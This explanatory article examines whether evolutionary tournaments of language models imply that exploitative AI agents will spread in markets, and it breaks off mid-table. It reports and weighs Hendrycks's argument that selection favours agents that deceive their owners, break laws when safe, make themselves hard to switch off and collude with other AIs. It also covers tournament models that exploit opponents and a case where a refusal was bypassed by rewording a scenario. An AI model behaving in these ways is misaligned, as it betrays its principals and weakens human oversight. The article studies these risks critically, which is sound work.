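# Do ruthless language models win? What evolutionary tournaments imply for populations of deployed AI agents

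## How evolutionary tournaments work and what it means for a deployed agent to be selected

An evolutionary tournament is a computer experiment in which players meet in a repeated game, collect points, and leave more or fewer copies of themselves in the next phase depending on how they scored. Researchers have run such tournaments with short hand-written programs for more than forty years. Recently they have also entered language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and in some of these tournaments the models that exploit their opponents have multiplied. The same kinds of model now work as agents: programs that browse, buy, negotiate and send email on behalf of a person or organisation, known as the agent's principal. That raises a practical question. If exploitative models multiply in a tournament, should anyone expect ruthless agents to multiply in markets? (A ruthless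 or exploitative agent is one that defects against, deceives or squeezes others whenever it expects to profit.)

### The game and its basic strategies

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. Two firms' purchasing agents face something similar when each can either disclose its real constraints, which helps them find a good deal, or exaggerate them to get a better price.

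In a single round, a player has no selfish reason to cooperate. Repetition creates one, because each player can base its next move on the other's last. Experimenters usually end matches at random, with a set termination probability after each round, because a player who knew which round was last would have a reason to defect in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. A match lasts ten rounds on average if the termination probability is 10%, but only about 1.3 if it is 75%, which leaves little future benefit to gain from cooperating.

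Explanations of the repeated game mostly rely on three strategies. Always-defect and always-cooperate do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat is a reciprocator that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, an always-defect player scores 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a round-robin tournament of this game, and tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won. It won again in a second tournament, held to see whether anyone could beat it. Axelrod then reran the contest with the number of copies of each strategy rising or falling according to its score, and a handful of strategies that never defected first took over the population.

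### Three ways of turning scores into copies

Axelrod's replay needed a rule for converting scores into descendants, and so has every tournament since. These scores are called fitness. Researchers use three main rules, and the differences between them matter when we consider markets.

The simplest selection rule is proportional reproduction, known mathematically as replicator dynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the single-generation version, in which a type's new share of the population equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness.

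In an example population of 60 agents, 30 always cooperate, 30 always defect, and all play single rounds against partners drawn at random. Half of a cooperator's partners cooperate and half defect, so its expected score is half of 3 plus half of 0, or 1.5. A defector expects half of 5 plus half of 1, or 3. The average is 2.25. The cooperators' new share is 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2.25, which is one third, and the defectors' is two thirds. The next generation therefore has 20 cooperators and 40 defectors, and its average score is 1.89. The generation after that has about 11 cooperators, and the average continues to fall toward 1. A type's share grows when it scores above the average, so it can take over a population even while lowering every agent's score, including its own.

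The next example replaces the always-cooperate players with tit-for-tat players, and matches can now repeat. The table shows one generation at three termination probabilities, again starting from 30 agents of each type.

| Termination probability | Average rounds | Fitness of tit-for-tat | Fitness of always-defect | Tit-for-tat players in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19.5 | 12 | 37 of 60 |
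| 25% | 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 33 of 60 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 2.17 | 3.33 | 24 of 60 |

The payoffs, the players and the reproduction rule are the same in every row. In an even mix of these two types, the reciprocator does better when the termination probability is below 40%, and the exploiter does better when it is above 40%. So an experimenter can make either type "win" by choosing how long matches last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used these three probabilities with language models, but also capped matches at 30 rounds.

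Two further settings control how fast a population changes. One is base fitness, a constant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds to every individual's score to represent its fitness before any interaction. If each agent in the one-round example has a base fitness of 10, cooperators score 11.5 and defectors score 13, and 28 cooperators remain after one generation instead of 20. Defectors still score 1.5 points more than cooperators, but that gap is now small relative to their total scores. The other setting is how steeply reproduction increases with fitness. Payne and Alloui-Cros squared each type's relative fitness to amplify selection, so a type scoring 20% above the average grows by 44% before rounding, instead of 20%.

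The Moran process works on a small population of fixed size and changes one member at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran it on populations of 12. Each player plays every other player. The program then picks one to clone, with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The clone replaces a member chosen uniformly at random, and the cycle repeats until all the players are of one type. In a three-player illustration, the population starts with one aggressive, one cooperative and one neutral player. The neutral player is cloned, and the clone happens to replace the aggressive one. Aggression can then never return, because this version has no mutation.

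Luck plays a much larger part here than in the replicator arithmetic. Suppose a population is evenly split and defectors have twice the fitness of cooperators, as in the one-round example. In any one step, the defectors gain a member with probability one third, lose one with probability one sixth, and otherwise stay at the same number. Even a type with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. A report that aggressive players took over in 30% of runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many there were at the start. If they were a third of the population, 30% is slightly less than chance alone would produce.

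The remaining rule, imitating more successful peers, looks most like a market. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant defined by the model it runs on and whether the user told it to be selfish or to serve the group. After the assistants have played, each user looks at one other user at random and may copy that person's setup. The probability of copying is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much better the other user did and β sets the strength of selection. In the main experiment, β is 1 and payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who did better by the largest possible margin only 73% of the time. Selection is therefore weak in any one generation, but the simulation runs for 2,000 generations.

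This rule also makes an assumption about what users know, which the other two leave unstated. Users learn which model and attitude a peer chose and roughly how well the assistant performed. They don't see the strategy it followed, because even its owner usually can't. So a user may copy a successful setup without knowing whether the success came from skill or from cheating somebody.

### What gets copied when agents are products

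Evolutionary game theory can apply to agents even though they do not breed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "evolution" in these models can mean cultural change, the spread of beliefs and norms. The mathematics requires only variation, some inheritance, and a link between a trait and how often people copy, buy or keep whatever has it. For a deployed agent, selection pressure means that link.

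Several ordinary commercial decisions could select among deployed agents. Users adopt or drop an agent, firms copy prompts and settings that worked in one department to another, and developers release successors based partly on what sold. Agents may also come to hire each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes chains in which one agent answers a user with the help of several others, and credit for the result passes back along the chain. Agents that contribute more could then charge more, and their reputation would bring them further work. The paper also warns that agents in such an economy may become selfish and exploit specific weaknesses in others' behaviour.

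None of these decisions matches a tournament rule exactly. A user who switches after hearing about a friend's agent is close to the imitation model. A company that moves budget each quarter towards its better-performing configurations is close to proportional reproduction. A new model release fits worst. It resembles mutation, but developers change a model on purpose, with some idea of what the change should do, whereas Willis and colleagues' simulations replace a user's model or attitude with a random alternative 0.25% of the time.

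It also matters what is being selected, because tournaments and markets can copy things at different levels. A hotel chain, for example, might use booking agents to negotiate with travellers' agents. If the chain notices that branches earn more when their agent bluffs about availability, and sends the bluffing prompt to every branch, it is selecting among instructions. The model is unchanged and would have followed an honest prompt too. If the chain instead replaces one company's model with another's because the new one drives harder bargains under the same prompt, it is selecting among models. If many customers make the same switch, the new model's developer earns more and can spend more on its next model, which is selection among developers.

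The experiments differ in what multiplies. In the 2025 work by Willis and colleagues, it is a prompted attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). Each population runs on strategies from one model, so the outcome cannot show one developer's models displacing another's. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models identical prompts and let the models themselves multiply. The 512-user simulation copies model and attitude as a pair, though each can mutate separately. None of these designs copies developers. A claim that markets will breed ruthless developers, or ruthless future models, needs a further argument, because traits are passed on less faithfully at those levels. A copied prompt is identical to the original, and every customer of a given model version gets the same weights (the numbers that training sets), but a successor model may behave quite differently from its predecessor even though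 the same developer made both.

Personal agents reached millions of consumers in 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. But selection depends heavily on whether people keep using an agent, which the number of accounts doesn't measure. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from some weeks after the launch, in which a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

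Most of that shopping is also not yet a game between agents, because Muse largely works through websites built for people. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart to define how a consumer's agent deals securely with a business's agent, and that Meta's finance chief expects uneven adoption. The encounters that tournaments model are therefore on the way, but the millions of Muse accounts can't be counted as players in a prisoner's dilemma.

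### What the inference has to assume

Exploitative models multiplied in a tournament, but concluding that ruthless agents will therefore multiply in markets requires four assumptions. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the less any of them holds, the weaker the inference. If one fails completely, the tournament gives no reason to expect deployed agents to be ruthless, though this doesn't show that they will be cooperative.

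1. Exploiters win the tournament. This is a question of fact about particular experiments, and the arithmetic above shows why the answer could differ from one to the next: match length alone can reverse it.

2. The payoff inside the game resembles whatever gets an agent adopted. In a tournament points are fitness because the experimenter says so. A customer may keep an agent because it is cheap, or reliable, or already connected to their email, and all of that acts like base fitness, diluting whatever exploitation earns. Willis and colleagues state that their imitation model omits brand loyalty, switching costs and every preference other than payoff. The developer's income can also come from somebody other than the user. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so an agent that squeezed every merchant as hard as possible might please its users and still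 be bad for Meta.

3. The surroundings are alike. Tournament designs settle how often partners meet again, whether they recognise each other and who else is in the population. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each model the history of its current match, and list among their departures from nature that strategies come from a fixed menu and that similar players do not cluster together. In the 512-user simulation, players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. A marketplace with verified identities and repeat customers would be different from both, and one full of throwaway accounts might be worse than either.

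4. Nobody corrects the result. A tournament runs from one generation to the next without anyone stepping in to discipline the winners. In deployment, a developer can retrain a model that cheats, a principal can rewrite its instructions, and a platform can ban it, all before the next round of copying.

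## Whether exploitative model families win the tournaments

Most of the evidence that ruthless models outcompete others comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros, who made rival model families (the successive models of one developer, such as Gemini, GPT or Claude) compete for places in one population. Gemini took two thirds of the places in one of their seven tournaments. It never finished alone in first place in the other six, and OpenAI's model finished ahead of it in one of them. In later experiments with newer models, aggression was mostly a disadvantage, except when moves misfired or the competing group was very small.

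### One clear win in seven tournaments

The first six tournaments each started with 24 agents: two copies of a Gemini model, two of an OpenAI model and two of each of ten classic programs. The programs included tit-for-tat, some variants of it, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, a Bayesian program and Random. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats any move that just earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. The Bayesian program estimates from its opponent's moves which of four simple strategies it faces and plays the best reply. Random chooses each move by coin flip. Each tournament had five phases. In the first, every agent played every other, for a total of 276 matches. The researchers then adjusted the number of copies of each type before starting the next phase.

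The seventh tournament had 20 agents, four each of Gemini, OpenAI's model, Anthropic's Claude, the Bayesian program and Random. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, using small models that the developers have since replaced. The two "basic" tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rest used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last one also included Claude 3 Haiku. Each model received the payoffs, the termination probability, the moves so far and an instruction to maximise its total score.

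The table gives the final number of copies and the share of moves on which each family cooperated.

| Tournament (termination probability) | Gemini copies | OpenAI copies | Most numerous type | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models (10%) | 2 | 2 | Win-stay-lose-shift, 6 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Basic models (25%) | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat, 3 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Advanced models (10%) | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
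| Advanced models (25%) | 2 | 2 | All types level at 2 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Advanced models (75%) | 16 | 0 | Gemini, 16 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Advanced models, Random re-added each phase (10%) | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat, 4 each | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Three families (10%) | 6 | 3 | Bayesian and Gemini, 6 each | 92.5% | 95.7% |

These numbers come from the population tables because the paper's discussion differs from them in two places. In the discussion, Gemini has 4 copies in the run that kept re-adding Random, but the row adds up to 24 only if Gemini has 3. The discussion also describes the basic OpenAI model as declining at 25%, but it held its 2 copies throughout.

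At a 75% termination probability, most matches last a single round, so defecting is advantageous, and Gemini defected almost every time. It grew from 2 copies to 4, then 8, then 17, before falling to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. The other eight agents at the end were all copies of suspicious tit-for-tat, a program that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. In matches this short, it behaves almost exactly like always-defect. The run rewarded opening with defection, and even this very simple program quadrupled its numbers by doing so.

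Gemini won that run with only the fourth-best average score, at 2.207 points a move against 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. The two averages cover different periods. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when it could still earn 3 points a move with cooperators. Gemini also played in the last two, when everyone left was defecting and earning about 1. It won by scoring above the average of the players present at the time, even as that average fell.

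The other results are harder to interpret because the researchers squared the relative scores and then rounded the number of copies to whole agents. A type with two copies therefore gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average (2 × 1.12² is about 2.5), and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. In the advanced 25% tournament every type scored within that range, so the numbers of copies didn't change in five phases, even though Gemini had the fourth-best score and OpenAI's model the eighth. In the advanced 10% tournament OpenAI's model had one more copy than Gemini but averaged only 0.01 points a move more, so another run could easily reverse their order.

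Rounding may also have exaggerated OpenAI's last place in the three-family contest, where its model fell from 5 copies to 3 in a single step. When rounding produces too many agents, the researchers remove the surplus from the lowest-scoring surviving type. Suppose that Random scored 32% below average in the third phase and the other four types each scored about 8% above it. Random's last copy disappears, and the others round to 5 for Claude and 6 each for the Bayesian program, Gemini and OpenAI. That makes 23 agents for 20 places, so the lowest-scoring of the four loses three copies, however small the gap. If that was OpenAI's model, the final counts are 5, 6, 6 and 3, which match the published result exactly. The real scores may have been different, but this reconstruction shows that Gemini could finish with twice as many copies as OpenAI without playing much better.

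404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* reported that Gemini "came out on top" in this contest, with Claude close behind. The article left out the Bayesian program, which tied with Gemini there and finished level with it or ahead in every tournament except the 75% one. (The Bayesian program is no saint either. It exploits any opponent that it classifies as an unconditional cooperator.)

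### Ruthless, or responsive to the odds

Gemini's cooperation rate ranged from 2.2% in the harshest tournament to 92.5% in the three-family contest. An agent with a fixed tendency to exploit would not vary that much, so "adaptive" may describe Gemini 2.5 Flash better than "ruthless". GPT-4o mini changed its behavior much less, and if its goal was points, it changed in the wrong direction, cooperating most in the tournament where cooperation was least rewarding.

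Gemini's responses to the previous round are better evidence that it played harshly. In the advanced 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated 3.4% of the time immediately after an opponent exploited it, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini also usually defected again after exploiting a cooperating opponent, returning to cooperation only 20.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o mini. In the three-family contest, Claude returned to cooperation after 64.7% of its successful defections and Gemini after 15.9%.

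The harsher families did not consistently do better, though. Claude, by far the most forgiving of the three, ended with 5 copies, just behind Gemini and ahead of the OpenAI model.

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini's cooperation in that contest as a sign that it recognised more capable opponents and adjusted. But the results can also be explained without such recognition. In every tournament except the 75% one, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a round of mutual cooperation with more cooperation at least 98% of the time. Its cooperation rate would therefore rise among opponents that cooperate on 96% of their moves, even if it didn't recognise who they were.

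The evidence for real adaptation is stronger for match length. The researchers asked for a written reason before every move, and in a coded sample about 94% of Gemini's reasons referred to how long the match might last, compared with 76% of OpenAI's. On one of its rare cooperative moves in the 75% tournament, Gemini put the expected length of the match at four rounds (the true figure is 1.33) and argued that building trust would therefore be worthwhile. A model's written reasons don't always drive its choices, but here the unusual move fits the miscalculation, which suggests that Gemini was responding to how long it expected the match to last.

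An adaptive agent is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about markets. It would treat a supplier well if its principal expected to deal with that supplier for years, but it might cheat a stranger it will never meet again. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros told every model to maximise its own total, and in the 75% tournament Gemini followed that instruction more competently than its rival.

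### Aggression as an instruction

A principal usually picks a model once and gives it many different instructions. In 2025, Willis and colleagues tested which instructions would spread among the users of a single model. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, 25 of each. They used three prompt styles: a direct request in the language of game theory, a prompt that had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and a disguised scenario such as a trade negotiation. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing findings, so the researchers changed the scenario to one about commercial engineering.) ChatGPT-4o then translated all the strategies into code.

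In the Moran process that followed, each player drew one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random before every 1,000-round match. Each run started with four players of each attitude. Aggressive players took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt style, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The measured payoffs explain most of this. With ChatGPT-4o and the direct prompt, two cooperative players each earned 3.00 points a round when they played each other. A cooperative player earned 1.55 against an aggressive one, which earned 2.09. Two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. In the balanced population, a cooperative player faces four aggressive, three cooperative and four neutral opponents, and averages 2.47 points. An aggressive player averages 2.08. It outscores its cooperative opponents when it plays them but has a lower overall average because cooperative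 players earn so much from each other.

When eight of the twelve players are aggressive at the start, the same payoffs give both types an average of 1.94. Aggression took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly its starting share of 67%. With the other prompt styles and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggression won less often from the same start, between 35% and 50% of the time.

This design makes cooperation look more successful because the "neutral" strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Both mostly opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat, so a "balanced" population was in practice two thirds reciprocators. It therefore matters little whether a run ends all-cooperative or all-neutral. The informative number is how often aggression wins compared with its starting share.

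Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran 500 Moran processes per condition where Willis and colleagues had run 100. The four models and three prompt styles make twelve cases. When the population began balanced and every move was carried out as intended, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten cases and the neutral attitude in the other two. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, averaged across the twelve cases, with the lowest and highest case in brackets.

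| Aggressive players at the start | Chance alone | No noise | 10% of moves flip at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 65% (52–77%) |

Aggressive players won 52% to 77% of runs. This doesn't show that ruthlessness wins, because they started with two thirds of the places and on average won slightly less often than that. Three cases exceeded 67%, all with Gemini models, at 77%, 73% and 70%. (Zúñiga Bolívar counts only two in the text.) The 70% result is close enough to the starting share that it could be luck.

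Noise still hurt cooperative and neutral players. Without it, they could often recover even when outnumbered two to one, but they lost most of that ability once it was added. Willis and colleagues suggest that random errors protect aggressive players, because a player who can't tell whether a defection was deliberate has less reason to retaliate. An error rate of 10% per move is high, but deployed agents do misread pages and fill in forms wrongly, and their counterparts can't easily tell these mistakes from deliberate tricks.

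Self-criticism also helped aggressive strategies. Asking any of the four newer models to critique and rewrite its strategies narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative attitudes, as it had in the 2025 experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression won 2% of balanced, noiseless runs under the direct prompt and 23% after self-criticism, which is still below a third. But users routinely ask models to check and improve their work, and this could make aggression more effective even when they don't intend it.

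### Whether the family is what matters

Each of these Moran populations again ran on a single model, so the 77% figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash means that Gemini agents prompted to be aggressive displaced Gemini agents prompted to be cooperative or neutral, not that Gemini displaced GPT. The figure suggests that an aggressive prompt would benefit users of that model more than users of GPT-5.4 Mini, for which the corresponding results were 52% to 66%.

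Zúñiga Bolívar found that the provider was the strongest correlate of the outcome, but warned against treating it as the cause. Each provider's model translated its own strategies into code, so an apparent difference in temperament could come from programming skill. Training data and alignment choices also vary between providers, and the study's design can't separate these factors. Results also differed between the two Google models. With the direct prompt, a balanced population and no noise, aggression won 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% each for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude and GPT. When the population started with an aggressive majority in the disguised scenario, aggression won 65% of runs for Flash and 60% for Pro.

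To remove the coding problem, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate every strategy written by models from four Chinese developers. Results still differed between developers. Under the direct prompt, aggression won 1% of balanced, noiseless runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Retranslating a tenth of the strategies with another model changed these figures by at most 4 percentage points, so the differences are probably real, though small compared with the 33% expected by chance. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggression won 55% to 80% of runs, and half of the twelve cases ended above its starting share. Cooperation was slightly less protected here than among the Western models.

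Another difficulty is that a family's behavior may change from one generation to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, most of which were played for an announced ten rounds. The study involved no selection, but it covers several generations of the same families. OpenAI's "Mini" models cooperated 50.3% of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5% in GPT-4.1 and 6.3% in GPT-5. The even smaller GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. Cooperation among Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, so the two families' 2025 reputations would have been a poor basis for choosing between them a couple of upgrades later.

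These trends warrant some caution. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so OpenAI's decline is partly specific to its cheapest models, and the frontier models played each fixed opponent only once per game. Other results suggest continuity. Under the direct prompt, Zúñiga Bolívar's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are nearly identical to the earlier ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, also reports "striking parallels" with the styles that Payne and Alloui-Cros described.

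These findings may be compatible, because how often a model cooperates and what makes it stop are separate traits. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round change resembles the sensitivity to match length that Gemini 2.5 Flash showed in 2025.

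A customer who stays with one developer and upgrades may get a model that behaves very differently, so the commercial success of a "ruthless family" would not reliably produce more ruthlessness.

### Newer models competing for the same places

A fair test of the premise needs rival models in one population. The 512-user simulation by Willis and colleagues includes rival models, but it copies attitudes along with them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared only models, using five that companies could plausibly deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

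In their game, a collective social dilemma, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with a probability that the researchers varied. The fair share is 2 units per round. The researchers measured what each model earned in groups that mixed two models, then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy agents that earned more.

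When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its groupmates. It typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If one such player is grouped with five who contribute their full share, the pool reaches 118, 2 short of the target. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, Qwen's 22 remaining units are then worth 2.2 on average, and each other player's 20 are worth 2.0. Withholding 2 units lowers Qwen's own expected payoff by nearly 18, but it still does better than the other five. Under this selection, the group reached its target 47% of the time at that risk level, against 76% when the researchers picked the model at random.

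In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won at moderate and high risk, almost always paying its exact fair share. Agents in this setting also compete with members of other groups, including groups that reached the target and kept their money, so hurting their own group is a worse strategy. Gemini replaced Qwen as the winner as soon as the population grew to seven or eight. At low risk, Qwen won at both population sizes.

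Qwen3-235B seems to have a habit of stopping at the end rather than a ruthless strategy. When the pool was one round of fair shares short of the target before the last round, it withheld its payment 92% of the time, and it did so about as often when the others' payments were already enough to reach the target. Playing only with copies of itself, it reached the target in 2% of games. With partners who never contributed, it gave more than usual. The habit helped it only because of how the researchers compared earnings. Selection can favour a model that harms its group whether or not the model is trying to gain by it, so a model's intentions can't be inferred from its tournament ranking alone.

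Huynh and colleagues found that the same models won under stronger selection and in larger populations, but not under weak selection or when they removed one of the candidate models. With only five candidates, the result therefore depends partly on which other models competed.

### How far the premise holds

The claim that exploitative model families win evolutionary tournaments is too strong. For families of language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, it rests on a single run, with a 75% termination probability and models that are now outdated. The family that won that run has since produced a model that succeeds by contributing its fair share.

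There is good evidence for a narrower claim. Exploitation spreads when partners seldom meet again, and harmful free-riding can spread when each agent only has to beat a few neighbours. Aggression usually loses ground in very long matches, but frequent errors mostly cancel this effect, and a population that starts out aggressive then tends to stay aggressive. Any of these conditions could arise in markets, so the tournaments give some reason for concern about one-off, error-prone dealings between agents. They give much less reason to expect a particular company's models to take over by being ruthless. Testing that would require putting the strongest current models from several developers into one population and repeating the contest many times at different match lengths, which none of these experiments does.

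## The view that competition will favour ruthless agents

The best-known argument that competition will produce ruthless AI predates the language-model tournaments and doesn't depend on them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building considerate ones. Later experiments support parts of this argument, showing that users who copy better-paid peers can drift into giving their assistants selfish instructions, and that selection can spread a harmful trait nobody asked for. The evidence that deceiving customers wins business is weaker.

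### Hendrycks's argument

Some people find it reassuring that AI never had to fight for survival. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, says AI systems therefore had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection starts later, once there are many agents and people keep copying some and dropping others.

He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI agents should meet all three. Companies will customise them for different jobs, even a model trained from scratch inherits designs and datasets that worked before, and some agents will win more users than others. These empirical claims already hold for commercial agents.

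What follows from the conditions is mathematics. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, which in its usual form reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of anything that alters the copies.

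In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the 30 cooperators scored 1.5 and the 30 defectors scored 3. If z is 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator, the covariance between z and score is 0.375 and the average score is 2.25. Selection therefore adds 0.375/2.25, or one sixth, to the defectors' share, which rises from half to two thirds. If developers then retrain one in four of the new defectors into cooperators, the second term is minus one sixth and the share returns to half. Meeting Lewontin's conditions allows selection to act, but doesn't guarantee that it will outweigh deliberate correction.

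So Hendrycks needs two further empirical claims, both open to dispute. One is that agents with fewer scruples spread faster. He supports it mainly with a story he calls hypothetical, in which companies give their agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the stricter agent can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe, so it will tend to perform better, and rivals will copy it or lose business. Hendrycks expects other unwelcome traits to spread in the same way. An agent that only appears useful may keep its users, and one that has made itself hard to switch off will outlast others.

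Extra options can't hurt an agent if nobody reacts to them, but other players do react. In the 2025 Moran-process experiments, aggressive strategies were free to cooperate but still usually lost ground because their opponents retaliated. An agent that never gets caught would escape retaliation, so whether competition favours ruthless agents depends heavily on how often people and other agents can detect a trick.

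The other claim is that selection will act faster than people can correct it. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human oversight step by step, because each month without a visible problem makes the checks look like a waste of money. He also expects AI generations to become very short. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the shift from programs like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, to deep learning. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while deep learning performs better but is much harder to understand. That trend is real, but it doesn't show that AI systems are becoming more selfish.

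One of his own examples supports the opposite view. Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer partly because Microsoft's browser had a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, so competition gave users more of what they wanted. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues similarly that AI companies' hurry to release models has also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Other critics compare the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals, in which breeders select for good behaviour.

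Hendrycks is fairly careful about this claim in the paper, writing that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". In later lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) states that it "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs".

Hendrycks worries that these agents will be selfish towards humans, but he thinks they may well cooperate with each other, since each can repay the other's help. He expects humans to have less and less to offer in return, and he doubts that kinship or group loyalty will protect them, because an AI has more in common with other AIs. Two purchasing agents could therefore deal honestly with each other while both mislead their owners. Tournaments between agents are a poor test of his conclusion, because it could be true even if cooperators win, and a win for exploiters would support it only indirectly.

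### Users who copy better-paid peers

The 2023 post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution objected that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a formal model would be more useful. The 512-user simulation by Willis and colleagues is such a model, and it resembles the way people use AI assistants more closely than the other experiments do.

Each user's assistant runs on GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. Before the simulation, the researchers had each model write 512 strategies per attitude for each game, first in words and then as code. An assistant plays one of these strategies, and its user may then copy a random peer's setup. The probability of copying depends on the payoff gap and on β, the strength of selection.

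With β at 1, a user has a 52.5% chance of copying a peer who did better by 0.1 (a tenth of the possible range) and a 47.5% chance of copying one who did worse by 0.1. This small difference accumulates over generations. Leaving aside chance and mutation, a setup that kept a lead of 0.1 over its only rival would grow from half of all users to 99% in about 90 of the simulation's 2,000 generations.

The users play three games of 20 rounds each, in groups of 4 or 64:

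- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or gives up 1 unit. If at least half the group gives, everyone receives 2.
- In the common resource game, players draw on a stock that regrows, like a fishery, and each takes either a modest share or twice as much.

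The next table shows the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare | Most common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
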